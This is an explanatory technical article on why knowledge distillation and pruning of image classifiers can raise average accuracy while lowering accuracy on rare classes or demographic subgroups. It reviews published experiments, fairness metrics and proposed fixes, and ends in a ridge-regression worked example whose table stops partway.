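# Why knowledge distillation can widen accuracy gaps between subgroups

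## What distillation and pruning do, and how a subgroup gap is measured

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and the aim is to keep most of the teacher's accuracy with much less computation. Pruning sets many of a network's weights to zero for the same purpose. Researchers have mostly judged both methods by average accuracy, the share of all test examples that a network classifies correctly, and by that measure both work well.

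A model's average accuracy can hold steady or rise while its accuracy falls on a subgroup, which is any part of the data, such as a rare class or an ethnic group. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the better-served and worse-served subgroups, in percentage points. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, found that distillation can raise a student's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on the hardest classes. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that the accuracy losses from pruning fall mostly on a small set of classes.

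A distilled student usually has fewer weights than its teacher and has learned from the teacher's outputs as well as from human annotations. Either difference could widen a gap, so finding the cause takes some care.

### From scores to a loss

A classifier computes one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, if a network produces the scores 3.6 for cat, 2.3 for fox, 1.1 for dog and 0 for rabbit from a photograph, softmax gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.02. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses these four probabilities to illustrate a teacher's view of a cat.

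Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which for classifiers is usually cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the annotated class. The loss for the photograph is 0.33 if an annotator labelled it "cat", and would be 3.9 if the label were "rabbit". The loss grows without limit as the probability of the annotated class approaches zero, so a confident mistake produces a much higher loss than a hesitant one.

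The annotator's label is one-hot, meaning all its weight is on a single class. Cross-entropy also works with labels that spread their weight over several classes. It is the sum, over all classes, of the label's weight times minus the logarithm of the network's probability. A soft label uses the teacher's probabilities as its weights, so it can show that a particular cat looks more like a fox than a rabbit, which the label "cat" cannot. Hanada (2026) proves in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the label's. Training on soft labels therefore pushes the student towards the teacher's whole distribution, including the teacher's errors.

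### The distillation loss

In practice most people use both kinds of label. For each training example the student's loss is

loss = (1 − α) × cross-entropy with the one-hot label + α × cross-entropy with the soft label

where α, the mixing weight, lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is ordinary training, and at α = 1 the student learns from the teacher alone. Some authors write the same thing differently. Fang and colleagues leave the one-hot term whole and add λ times a teacher term, which comes to the same objective with α = λ/(1 + λ), so a λ of 9 corresponds to an α of 0.9.

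Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, the two loss terms combine into a single cross-entropy if both use the student's ordinary probabilities. The label in that combined loss is a weighted average, with weight 1 − α on the annotation and α on the teacher's output, so a bad teacher can do more harm when α is large. Suppose the teacher gives 0.1 to the true class of a rare bird and 0.8 to a common lookalike. With α at 0.5, the blended label puts 0.55 on the true class and 0.40 on the lookalike, so the loss still favors the true class. With α at 0.9, the figures are 0.19 and 0.72, and the loss favors the lookalike.

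The other setting is the temperature, T. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) divides the scores by T before applying softmax. For the cat photograph, T = 2 turns 0.72, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.02 into 0.51, 0.26, 0.15 and 0.08, which flattens the distribution but keeps the order. Flattening gives small probabilities more influence on the loss. On handwritten digits, a good network nearly always gives the correct digit a probability close to 1. It might give one particular 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. Those ratios show which digits resemble which, but at T = 1 such small probabilities have almost no influence on the loss.

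Two papers that use the same α and T may not give the teacher the same influence, for two reasons. First, raising T shrinks the gradients (the corrections that training applies to the weights) from the soft-label term by a factor of about T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply that term by T² to keep the balance between the two kinds of label. Without that correction, an α of 0.9 at T = 4 gives the teacher much less influence than it appears to. Second, Hinton and colleagues apply the same T to the teacher's and student's scores during training and set it back to 1 afterwards, whereas the loss in *Teacher's pet* applies T only to the teacher's scores.

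People distil large networks because they are slow and expensive to run, and because a small network trained to imitate one often beats the same small network trained only on labels. In *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026), a large language model costs roughly $1.90 to $7.70 per thousand decisions, compared with $0.19 to $0.38 for the tuned 8-billion-parameter model that replaces it.

### Magnitude pruning

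Magnitude pruning sets the network weights with the smallest absolute values to zero until a chosen fraction of all weights, called the sparsity, is zero. Training continues during or after pruning so that the remaining weights can adjust.

Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, pruned networks in separate steps. They trained a network, deleted every weight below a threshold, and retrained it. This cut AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of average accuracy. Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, raised the sparsity gradually during training. Their schedule removes weights quickly at first and slowly towards the end, so a run that aims for 90% sparsity reaches about 79% at the halfway point. Later schedules raise sparsity in other ways. The one in *Finding Sparse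 Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) raises it at a constant rate and can start after a warm-up period without pruning.

A pruned network can be more accurate than a network built small, even when both have the same number of nonzero weights. Zhu and Gupta compared the two using MobileNet, an image classifier designed for phones. With 0.46 million nonzero weights each, the pruned version of the large network scored 61.8% on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the network built small scored 50.6%. A finding about pruned networks therefore may not apply to small students.

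### Four ways to average

Average accuracy weights each subgroup by its share of the test set, which is harmless when subgroups are of similar size but can mislead when they are not. Hanada gives the standard example: if 99% of patients in a test set have no cancer, a classifier that always answers "no cancer" is 99% accurate but useless for detecting cancer.

Other measures expose the problem. Balanced accuracy is the average of the subgroup accuracies, with each subgroup weighted equally, and it is 50% for the cancer classifier. Worst-class accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any class, here 0%. It is called worst-subgroup accuracy when the subgroups are something other than classes. Worst-k accuracy is the mean over the k classes with the lowest accuracy, so it falls between worst-class and balanced accuracy. Lukasik and colleagues define all of these as error rates, which are 100% minus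 the accuracy.

Worst-k accuracy is used because the accuracy of the single worst class is noisy. ImageNet's usual test set has 50 photographs per class, so one photograph changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points. Averaging over the ten worst classes reduces this noise. Worst-10 accuracy is still far below average accuracy. A 50-layer network that Lukasik and colleagues trained on one-hot labels had an average accuracy of 76.4% and a worst-10 accuracy of 23.6%.

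Worst-k accuracy can also mislead, because the k worst classes can differ between models. If it rises from model A to model B, the classes that were worst under A improved on average. If it falls, those classes may have kept their accuracy while others dropped below them. Measuring the change for a particular class requires comparing that class's accuracy under both models.

### Which model to compare with

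Papers on compression and fairness measure changes in the gap against different baselines, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, explicitly distinguish two. Comparing the distilled student with its teacher shows how the gap changes when a small model replaces a large one. Comparing the student with the same small model trained on one-hot labels shows the effect of the teacher's labels. In self-distillation, where teacher and student share an architecture, the two comparisons are the same. Pruning studies compare the pruned network with the unpruned one, with no teacher involved.

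Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, ran both distillation comparisons on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For one teacher and student at T = 2, they found that accuracy had shifted significantly relative to the average in 15 classes when they compared the student with its teacher, and in 5 when they compared it with the small model trained on one-hot labels. A significance threshold of 0.05 flags about 5 classes in 100 by chance, so the second count is almost no evidence that the choice of labels mattered at this setting.

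Two differences of gaps keep the causes apart:

capacity effect = gap of the small model trained on one-hot labels − gap of the teacher

label effect = gap of the distilled student − gap of the small model trained on one-hot labels

Adding the two differences cancels the small one-hot model's gap and leaves the distilled student's gap minus the teacher's gap, which is the total change. The split is therefore exact for any gap values.

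In this invented example, 90% of the test examples belong to a majority group and 10% to a minority group, and three models score as follows.

| Model | Majority | Minority | Average | Balanced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95 | 80 | 93.5 | 87.5 | 15 |
| Small model, one-hot labels | 91 | 72 | 89.1 | 81.5 | 19 |
| Distilled student | 93.5 | 68 | 90.95 | 80.75 | 25.5 |

The capacity effect is 19 − 15 = 4 points and the label effect is 25.5 − 19 = 6.5 points, for a total of 10.5. Distillation raised the small model's average accuracy from 89.1 to 90.95, so an engineer who looked only at the average would call it a success. With the majority weighted at 90%, its 2.5-point gain added 2.25 to the average, while the minority's 4-point loss subtracted only 0.4. The minority could have lost up to 22.5 points, falling from 72 to 49.5, without lowering the average. Balanced accuracy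 did fall, but only by 0.75.

Pruning research has its own terms, which are easy to confuse with these. *Balancing Act* (Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues, 2023) uses "accuracy gap" for one group's drop in accuracy between the unpruned and the pruned network, and "excess accuracy gap" for that drop minus the overall drop. For the teacher and distilled student above, the drops are 1.5 points for the majority, 12 for the minority and 2.55 overall, so the excess gaps are −1.05 and 9.45. With two groups, the difference between the excess gaps is the same figure as before, here 10.5 points.

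The capacity effect is a measured difference between two models that may differ in more than size. In the digit experiment of Hinton and colleagues, the large network made 67 test errors, a smaller one trained on labels made 146, and the same smaller network trained on soft labels made 74. Training with a teacher therefore removed most of the small network's shortfall. But the large network had also trained with regularisation (techniques that keep a network from memorising its examples) and randomly shifted images, and the small one had trained with neither, so the 79 extra errors cannot all be attributed to size. Different training recipes for the teacher and the one-hot baseline would confound the capacity effect in the same way.

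Sampling noise is the other worry. If the minority in the example had 100 test examples, an accuracy of 68% would have a standard error of about 4.7 points, more than the 4 points the group lost. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks for every setting, and Mohammadshahi and Ioannou trained five. Averaging over repeated training runs reduces the random variation between runs, but not the error that comes from which examples ended up in the test set.

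A gap can also narrow without any group's accuracy improving. In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026), distilled versions of the speech recogniser Whisper had smaller demographic gaps than their teachers in 21 of 27 test conditions, although recognition got worse for every group. Reports of a gap should therefore include each group's accuracy.

### Points or proportions

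Which group compression hurt more can depend on whether the increase in error is measured in percentage points or relative to the teacher's error rate. In the earlier table, the majority's error rate rises from 5% for the teacher to 9% for the small model trained on one-hot labels, and the minority's rises from 20% to 28%. The minority's increase is larger in points (8 against 4), but the majority's is larger in relative terms (80% against 40%). A group that starts with few errors needs only a few more to show a large relative increase.

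The label effect favors the majority on both measures. From the small one-hot model to the distilled student, the majority's error falls by 2.5 points, or 28%, while the minority's rises by 4 points, or 14%. When one group improves and the other gets worse, the ranking is the same on any scale. The two measures can give different rankings when both groups move in the same direction, as they usually do when a network simply gets smaller.

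Statistical tests also involve a choice between ratios and differences, though papers sometimes barely mention it. Hooker and colleagues state their null hypothesis as a ratio. If pruning affects all classes uniformly, each class's accuracy divided by the overall accuracy should stay constant. But their test uses the difference, class accuracy minus overall accuracy. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou use the ratio in both the hypothesis and the test. Suppose a class has 40% accuracy in a network that averages 80%, and compression lowers the average to 76%. An unaffected class should end up at 38% under the ratio and at 36% under the difference. If the class does end up at 38%, it has kept pace with the average under the ratio, but under the difference it has lost two points less than the average. The two standards differ more the further a class starts below the average, so the choice matters most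 for the low-accuracy classes at issue here.

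## Distilling image classifiers on ImageNet and long-tailed CIFAR

Self-distillation shows most clearly how soft labels affect a subgroup gap, because the teacher and student are the same size and the capacity effect is zero apart from random variation between training runs. Lukasik and colleagues started with this case, training a ResNet-34 (a 34-layer image classifier) on ImageNet and then a second ResNet-34 on a mixture of the one-hot labels and the first network's outputs. Compared with a ResNet-34 trained on one-hot labels alone, the student's accuracy was 0.4 points higher on average but 2.6 points lower on the worst ten classes.

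Lukasik and colleagues stopped the teacher's training early, following earlier research on distillation, so the teacher differed slightly from the one-hot baseline. The comparison still holds because its baseline is the one-hot network, not the teacher.

On ImageNet's test set, a 2.6-point drop on ten classes is about 13 of 500 photographs. It lowers the average over all 1,000 classes by only 0.026 points, which small gains on other classes easily offset. Accuracy on the worst k classes fell for every k up to 40, so the result does not depend on choosing ten.

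### Teachers and students of different depths

Lukasik and colleagues then repeated the experiment with networks of 18, 34 and 50 layers. Each row below compares the distilled student with the same network trained on one-hot labels, even when the student is smaller than the teacher. The last column is the first change minus the second, or how much further the worst ten classes fell behind the average.

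| Teacher depth | Student depth | Change in average accuracy | Change in worst-10 accuracy | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | +0.39 | −0.43 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 34 | +0.39 | −2.05 | 2.44 |
| 50 | 18 | −0.09 | −1.00 | 0.91 |
| 34 | 34 | +0.42 | −2.60 | 3.02 |
| 34 | 18 | +0.15 | −3.60 | 3.75 |
| 18 | 18 | −0.13 | −3.80 | 3.67 |

Worst-10 accuracy fell in all six pairs, but the loss did not grow steadily with the difference in size between teacher and student. Students of the same depth lost less when the teacher was deeper. A ResNet-18 lost 3.80 points when taught by another ResNet-18 and 3.60 when taught by a ResNet-34, but only 1.00 when taught by a ResNet-50, which was the most unequal pair. This is consistent with the harm coming from the teacher's mistakes, since deeper networks make fewer of them.

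Six pairs is a small sample, and the individual figures vary. The table shows a worst-10 loss of 0.43 for ResNet-50 self-distillation. When Lukasik and colleagues ran the same pair with a teacher trained without early stopping, the loss was 1.62 and average accuracy did not improve. An illustration at the start of their paper shows a loss of about 3. The direction is the same each time, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

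### Where distillation did no harm

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, and on CIFAR-100, distillation helped the hardest classes along with the rest. The students were ResNet-56 networks, again with teachers of the same depth.

Lukasik and colleagues suspected that distillation does harm when a network has too few examples to learn a class, so they made long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, called CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT. They deleted training images so that class sizes shrank by a constant factor from each class to the next, and the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. If the largest class keeps all its images, the smallest is left with 50 in CIFAR-10-LT and 5 in CIFAR-100-LT.

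| Dataset | Change in average accuracy | Change on the hardest classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.55 | +0.90 (worst class) |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.93 | +3.33 (worst class) |
| CIFAR-10-LT | +1.92 | +4.40 (worst class) |
| CIFAR-100-LT | +2.17 | −1.46 (worst 10) |

Only CIFAR-100-LT shows harm from distillation, where average accuracy rose from 43.22% to 45.39% but accuracy on the ten worst classes fell from 2.33% to 0.87%. One table in the paper mislabels this 1.46-point loss as the change in the single worst class. A later table shows that the worst class scored 0.00% both with and without distillation.

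Accuracy on these classes was already very low before distillation. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so the one-hot network got about 23 of 1,000 right and the distilled network about 9. That is a drop of about 1.4 points, or more than 60% in relative terms. A change in which classes are worst does not explain the drop, because accuracy also fell by about 2 points on the ten rarest classes, which are a fixed set.

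Results on CIFAR-10-LT show that rarity alone does not predict harm from distillation. Fifty images may be enough to learn one of ten classes, but five are clearly too few to learn one of a hundred. On ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of ImageNet, accuracy on the worst ten classes was zero with and without distillation, and accuracy on the worst hundred fell from 1.39% to 1.10% with distillation. On iNaturalist 2018, a naturally long-tailed collection of species photographs, accuracy on the worst 20 classes stayed at 5.00%.

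Later experiments back up the link with imbalance. Kim (2025), in *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher*, defined the tail as the third of classes with the fewest training images, so the tail is the same set of classes for every model. Kim ran plain distillation on a long-tailed TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with four teacher-student pairs and three degrees of imbalance. Overall accuracy rose in all 12 cases and tail accuracy fell in six. The falls became more common as the data became more skewed:

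- with 10 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest, the tail lost accuracy in one pair of four;
- with 20 times as many, it lost in two pairs;
- with 100 times as many, it lost in three.

On ImageNet-LT, where the ratio was at most 20, Kim found no harm. Tail accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.9 points in the six cases, about as much as average accuracy.

### Income records instead of photographs

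Lukasik and colleagues also tested subgroups defined by race and sex rather than by class. They used UCI Adult, a dataset of about 48,000 people in which the task is to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. The teacher was a random forest, which combined the predictions of 500 decision trees, and the student was a single tree trained with α = 0.9. Distillation raised the student's overall accuracy by 3.10 points, but the paper reports that accuracy fell by 5.94 points for Asian men and 2.38 points for Black women.

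The overall figure is balanced accuracy, which rose from 76.2% to 79.3%. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points on high earners and fell by 1.2 points on low earners. Ordinary average accuracy rose by only about 0.9 points, because just 24% of the people are high earners.

The two subgroup losses each cover one income level. Accuracy fell by 5.94 points for Asian and Pacific Islander men with low incomes but rose by 19.6 points for those with high incomes. Overall accuracy for these men therefore rose unless low earners outnumber high earners among them by more than 3.3 to 1, and the ratio in the whole dataset is about 3.2 to 1. The distilled tree seems to have predicted "high income" more often for men in general, so it misclassified fewer high earners and more low earners. Being wrongly classed as a high earner may still matter a great deal to the person concerned, but it is a different problem from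 lower accuracy for the group as a whole.

Black women lost 2.38 points among high earners and 0.14 among low earners. Some of the groups are tiny. The largest loss, 66.7 points for high-earning American Indian and Inuit women, could come from two changed answers out of three.

### The proposed cause: confident errors

To find out why distillation hurts some classes, Lukasik and colleagues measured the margins of the ResNet-56 teacher and its student on CIFAR-100-LT. A margin is the probability a model gives to the true class minus the highest probability it gives to any other class, so it is negative when the model is wrong. They sorted the 100 classes by the teacher's accuracy, split them into ten buckets, and averaged each model's margin over the test images in each bucket.

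The teacher's average margin was negative in five of the ten buckets, and in those the student was generally less accurate than the teacher. ImageNet showed a similar pattern among the 100 hardest classes. The teacher's margins turned negative in the last few groups of ten, and the distilled student did worse than the one-hot network on the last group.

One explanation is that the student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs on the training images and, if it does this well, also produces similar outputs on new images. The student then inherits the teacher's accuracy on each class, including those where the teacher fails.

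Inherited errors alone cannot explain harm in self-distillation, though. The teacher has the same architecture as the student and is trained on one-hot labels, so a student that copied it perfectly would match its accuracy on every class and leave the gap unchanged. For the student to end up worse, distillation must amplify the teacher's errors.

There is evidence that distillation widens accuracy gaps. When Lukasik and colleagues used each distilled student on CIFAR-100-LT as the teacher of the next, worst-10 accuracy fell from 3.00% for the one-hot network to 0.90% for the first student and 0.00% for the next two, while average accuracy stayed between 44% and 46%. In one of Kim's most skewed cases, the distilled student scored 3.99% on the tail, compared with 6.29% for the teacher and 6.88% for the small network trained on one-hot labels. The 2022 journal version of Lukasik and colleagues'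 paper adds a proof that distillation can harm underrepresented subgroups in certain regression settings.

The word "confident" may also be inaccurate. A negative average margin shows that the teacher is often wrong, but it is a much weaker measure of the teacher's confidence. For example, a teacher that gives 0.05 to the true class, 0.30 to one wrong class, and spreads the rest thinly over the other 98 has a margin of −0.25 but low confidence in every class.

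*SiNGER* (2025), which presents a method for distilling vision transformers (a family of image models), suggests that a teacher's uncertainty about rare classes may hurt its student. On iNaturalist 2019, the teacher's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities, rose most on rare classes. The student gained less on this dataset than in other tests, and was sometimes less accurate than the same small model trained without a teacher. The paper attributes this to uncertainty inherited from the teacher, but does not test that explanation separately.

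### When a wrong teacher flips the label

The simplest way for a teacher's error to reach the student is through the label on a single training example. In the earlier rare-bird example, the blended label favored the wrong class at an α of 0.9 but not at 0.5, so the threshold lies between those values.

Take two classes and a teacher with a margin of −m, where m is positive. The teacher's probabilities are then (1 − m)/2 for the true class and (1 + m)/2 for the wrong one. Mixing them with the one-hot label gives

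weight on the true class = (1 − α) + α(1 − m)/2

weight on the wrong class = α(1 + m)/2

The true class leads by the difference, which simplifies to 1 − α(1 + m). The lead turns negative, and the label flips, when

α > 1/(1 + m)

For a mildly wrong teacher with m = 0.1, α has to exceed 0.91 to flip the label. The threshold falls to 0.67 at m = 0.5 and to 0.5 at m = 1, where the teacher is certain of the wrong answer. So no label can flip if α is 0.5 or less. The condition holds for any number of classes, because the one-hot label gives the strongest wrong class no weight. Here m is the margin after the softmax at temperature T. A higher T usually makes m smaller and a flip less likely, but it doesn't change which class the teacher ranks first.

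On ImageNet, Lukasik and colleagues set α to 0.2 and T to 0.9. The true class therefore kept at least 0.8 of the weight on every training image, so the teacher's mistakes never flipped a label. On the CIFAR datasets, they trained on the teacher's outputs alone (α = 1), so a label flipped whenever the teacher misclassified a training image.

### Training images and test images

The remaining question is how often the teacher is wrong on the images the student trains on. Lukasik and colleagues measured their margins on test images, which makes sense because a large network tends to classify its own training images correctly, so margins on those images would reveal little.

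*What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan et al., 2023) reports that ResNets with more than about 20 layers classify practically all of their CIFAR-100 training images correctly. A ResNet-56 teacher on the smaller CIFAR-100-LT should do the same. Training accuracy on ImageNet is well below 100%, and *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon et al., 2023) reports 78% for a ResNet-18.

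A label can flip only if the teacher misclassifies the training image and α is high enough. On ImageNet, the teacher makes many mistakes but α is too low, so flipped labels cannot explain the harm. On CIFAR-100-LT, α is high enough but the teacher makes almost no mistakes on the training images, so flipped labels probably explain very little of the harm.

Results on the CIFAR-100-LT training images are consistent with this. Lukasik and colleagues compared the probabilities that the teacher and student gave to the annotated class, and on rare classes the teacher's was generally higher. The student received mostly correct labels for rare training images but fitted them less well than the teacher had. The damage must therefore occur in generalisation, when a student trained on slightly softened but correct labels classifies new images.

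Nagarajan and colleagues describe one way this could happen. In more than 20 settings, they plotted the teacher's probability for its top answer on each image against the student's probability for the same answer. In all their image settings, the student tended to be even less confident than the teacher on images where the teacher's confidence was low. This often happened on the training images, and in self-distillation, where the student has enough capacity to match the teacher.

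They attribute the effect to gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step. In linear regression, gradient descent learns strong patterns quickly and weak ones slowly. A student trained on the teacher's outputs learns only a fraction of what the teacher learned, which was itself only a fraction of the full pattern, so the two fractions multiply. With equal training times, a pattern that the teacher has learned to 95% reaches about 90% in the student, but one that the teacher has learned to 40% reaches only 16%.

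A student often benefits from exaggerating its teacher's low confidence. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave some CIFAR-100 training images wrong labels, the teacher had low confidence in those labels and the student had even less, and a self-distilled ResNet-56 gained 3 points of accuracy over its teacher. But an image from a class with five examples resembles a mislabelled one, since both are unusual images whose labels have little support from the rest of the data. A student that discounts bad labels would plausibly discount rare classes too. This is an inference, because Nagarajan and colleagues did not measure accuracy by class frequency.

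*What do larger image classifiers memorise?* supports a closely related explanation. Its memorisation score for a training example is the network's accuracy on that example when it is in the training set, minus the accuracy when it is left out. A score near 1 means the network gets the example right only if it was trained on it. To estimate the scores, Lukasik, Nagarajan and their co-authors trained 400 networks per setting, each on a random 70% of the data.

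In "What do larger image classifiers memorise?", Lukasik et al. found that distillation reduces memorisation, mostly on the examples that larger networks memorise more than smaller ones, which tend to be ambiguous or mislabelled. They credit this for the better average accuracy of distilled students. The paper builds on work by Feldman, who argued that in some settings a model has to memorise in order to generalise. This may apply to a class with only five training images, because the network has so few examples to learn from. If so, distillation could harm rare classes even if the teacher makes no errors. However, the experiments used standard benchmarks and did not test this on long-tailed data.

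A teacher's training errors can still harm the student. Nagarajan and colleagues trained two ResNet-56 teachers on CIFAR-100, one that fitted every training image and one that fitted only half of them, and distilled each into another ResNet-56 using the teacher's labels alone. The perfect teacher's student was more accurate than a network trained on one-hot labels, and the imperfect teacher's student was less accurate. Switching to one-hot labels partway through training helped with the imperfect teacher and hurt with the perfect one. These are average accuracies, but they show that the teacher's mistakes on its training data pass to the student when α is 1.

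### Trusting the teacher less on hard classes

If the teacher's failures cause the harm, it should help to rely less on the teacher for the classes where it fails. Lukasik and colleagues built two methods on this idea. AdaAlpha replaces the single mixing weight α with a separate α for each class, in these steps:

1. Set aside part of the training data. For the balanced datasets this is a random 20%. For CIFAR-100-LT it is 20 images per class, or half the class if it has 40 images or fewer.
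2. Train a teacher on the remaining images.
3. For each image set aside, take the probability that this teacher gives to the true class and subtract the average probability that it gives to the other classes.
4. Average the result over all the images of a class. That is the class's α, with negative values set to zero.
5. Train the student with the usual loss, using for each image the α of its annotated class.

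The quantity in step 3 subtracts the average probability of the other classes, while the margin described earlier subtracts the highest. With L classes and a probability p for the true class, it equals (Lp − 1)/(L − 1), which for 100 classes is nearly p itself. A teacher that gives the true class an average probability of 0.1 gets an α of 0.09, even if it usually gives 0.8 to a similar class. Its influence drops to zero only when p falls below 0.01, which is worse than a uniform guess. The α rule is still a strong safeguard, because any class on which the teacher averages less than about 0.5 gets an α too low for a label to flip.

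AdaMargin changes the loss instead. Cross-entropy with the annotated label is the logarithm of 1 plus a sum over the wrong classes, in which each term grows with the wrong class's score minus the true class's score. AdaMargin multiplies each term by the wrong class's α divided by the true class's α. If a hard class has an α of 0.1 and an easy one has 0.8, the easy class's term is multiplied by eight when the hard class is the true one. This is equivalent to adding about 2.1 to the easy class's score during training, so the student has to learn to score the hard class that much higher to compensate.

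| Dataset | Measure | One-hot | Distillation | AdaAlpha | AdaMargin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Average | 73.31 | 75.24 | 75.43 | 75.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | Worst 10 | 52.12 | 54.65 | 56.42 | 56.62 |
| ImageNet | Average | 76.38 | 76.35 | 76.57 | 76.36 |
| ImageNet | Worst 10 | 23.64 | 22.02 | 23.22 | 23.20 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Average | 43.22 | 45.39 | 48.57 | diverged |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Worst 10 | 2.33 | 0.87 | 4.20 | diverged |
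| ImageNet-LT | Average | 45.41 | 45.98 | 46.15 | diverged |
| ImageNet-LT | Worst 100 | 1.39 | 1.10 | 1.08 | diverged |

AdaAlpha did best on CIFAR-100-LT, where it more than recovered the accuracy that the worst ten classes had lost to distillation and raised average accuracy by over 3 points. On ImageNet it recovered 1.20 of the 1.62 points that the worst ten classes had lost, so the one-hot network remained slightly ahead on them. On ImageNet-LT it did not help the worst hundred classes. Lukasik and colleagues overstate these results when they write that AdaAlpha consistently improves worst-class accuracy over plain distillation. Worst-class accuracy was no better on ImageNet and slightly lower on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-LT.

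AdaMargin failed to train on either of the larger long-tailed datasets. Lukasik and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity to the α values, which they had to estimate from a couple of images for the rarest classes. That is plausible because the multiplier has the true class's α in its denominator, so it grows without bound as that α approaches zero.

On the CIFAR datasets, AdaAlpha also differs from plain distillation by using one-hot labels, so some of its gain might come simply from mixing them in. Lukasik and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 by randomly shuffling the α values among the classes. Worst-10 accuracy fell from 56.59% to 53.10%, below the 54.65% of plain distillation, and average accuracy fell from 75.52% to 74.56%, so it does matter which classes get the low values.

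However, a cruder method, which dropped the teacher entirely for the hardest 10% of classes and kept it for the rest, reached a worst-10 accuracy of 55.79%, within the run-to-run variation of AdaAlpha's result. The test used the balanced CIFAR-100, where plain distillation had not harmed the hard classes. Lukasik and colleagues did not report the shuffled version for CIFAR-100-LT, where there was the most harm to repair.

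Kim corrects the teacher's labels. The soft-label loss splits exactly into two parts. The first compares the total probability that the teacher and student give to the head (the most common third of classes), the middle and the tail. The second compares their distributions within each of these groups, weighted by the teacher's total for that group. A teacher that favors common classes distorts both parts, because it gives the tail too little total probability, which also reduces the weight on the comparison within the tail. Kim rescales the teacher's group totals to be equal over each batch of training images and weights the three within-group comparisons equally.

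On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance of 100, a small ResNet trained on one-hot labels scored 13.38% on the tail classes, and its teacher scored 15.28%. The student trained with Kim's corrected loss scored 27.21%, and its overall accuracy rose from 42.48% to 51.08%. Its tail accuracy was nearly double the teacher's, which is good evidence that the tail classes were learnable from the data. The result is weaker evidence about how much the teacher contributed to the harm, because Kim's main comparisons are with other distillation methods and do not include a small network trained without a teacher on labels reweighted towards rare classes. Such reweighting might account for much of the gain.

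## Why the average can improve while a minority loses: a regression worked by hand

In self-distillation, harm to rare classes must come from the student copying its teacher imperfectly, and ridge regression shows how that can happen. It predicts a number instead of a class, but its solution has an exact formula, so we can calculate each group's error in a few lines of arithmetic.

### How ridge regression shrinks a coefficient

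Linear regression predicts a number y by multiplying each feature by a coefficient and adding up the results. It chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors on the training data. When there are few examples, those coefficients partly fit noise. Ridge regression adds a penalty to this sum, a constant λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which pulls every coefficient towards zero.

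Take a single feature x with coefficient b. Ridge minimises

sum of (y − bx)² + λb²

Setting the derivative to zero gives b = (sum of xy)/(s + λ), where s is the sum of x² over the training examples. Without the penalty the denominator would be s alone, so ridge keeps the fraction

a = s/(s + λ)

of the unpenalised coefficient. A hundred training examples with x = 1 make s = 100, and with λ = 1 ridge keeps 99% of the coefficient. One such example makes s = 1, and ridge keeps half.

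With several features, the same formula holds for each one if no two overlap, meaning that the product of any two features sums to zero over the training set. If features do overlap, we can find weighted combinations of them that don't, and apply the formula to those. These combinations are called the directions of the data, or eigendirections, and s is the strength of a direction.

Suppose we distil the model into a second ridge regression with the same features and the same λ. The teacher's predictions lie exactly on a line with slope a times the unpenalised coefficient. An unpenalised student would recover that slope, but a ridge student multiplies it by a again, giving a² times the unpenalised coefficient. From teacher to student, the share of the unpenalised coefficient that remains falls from 99% to 98% in a strong direction and from 50% to 25% in a weak one.

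### Three features and two groups

This example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic short. The penalty λ and the variance of the random noise in the labels are both 1. Majority examples make up 90% of the test set and minority examples 10%.

Majority examples have two features. One has a strength of 100 and a true coefficient of 1. The other has a strength of 1 and a true coefficient of 0, so it does not affect the label. Minority examples have one feature, with a strength of 1 and a true coefficient of 1. Every test example has the value 1 on each of its group's features.

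The irrelevant feature represents the many weak, irrelevant features of real data. If a total strength of 1 were spread over a hundred majority training examples, the feature's value in each would be only about 0.1, and it would take around a hundred such features to add as much error as this one does.

A group's error here means the expected squared difference between the prediction and the true value without label noise. Shrinkage contributes a squared bias of (1 − a)²b², where b is the true coefficient. Label noise contributes variance, because it makes the unpenalised coefficient vary around the truth with variance 1/s, and shrinkage cuts that to a²/s. So

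error = (1 − a)²b² + a²/s

and the student's error follows from replacing a with a².

| Feature | Teacher keeps | Teacher's error (bias + variance) | Student keeps | Student's error (bias + variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, relevant | 0.990 | 0.0001 + 0.0098 = 0.0099 | 0.980 | 0.0004 + 0.0096 = 0.0100 |
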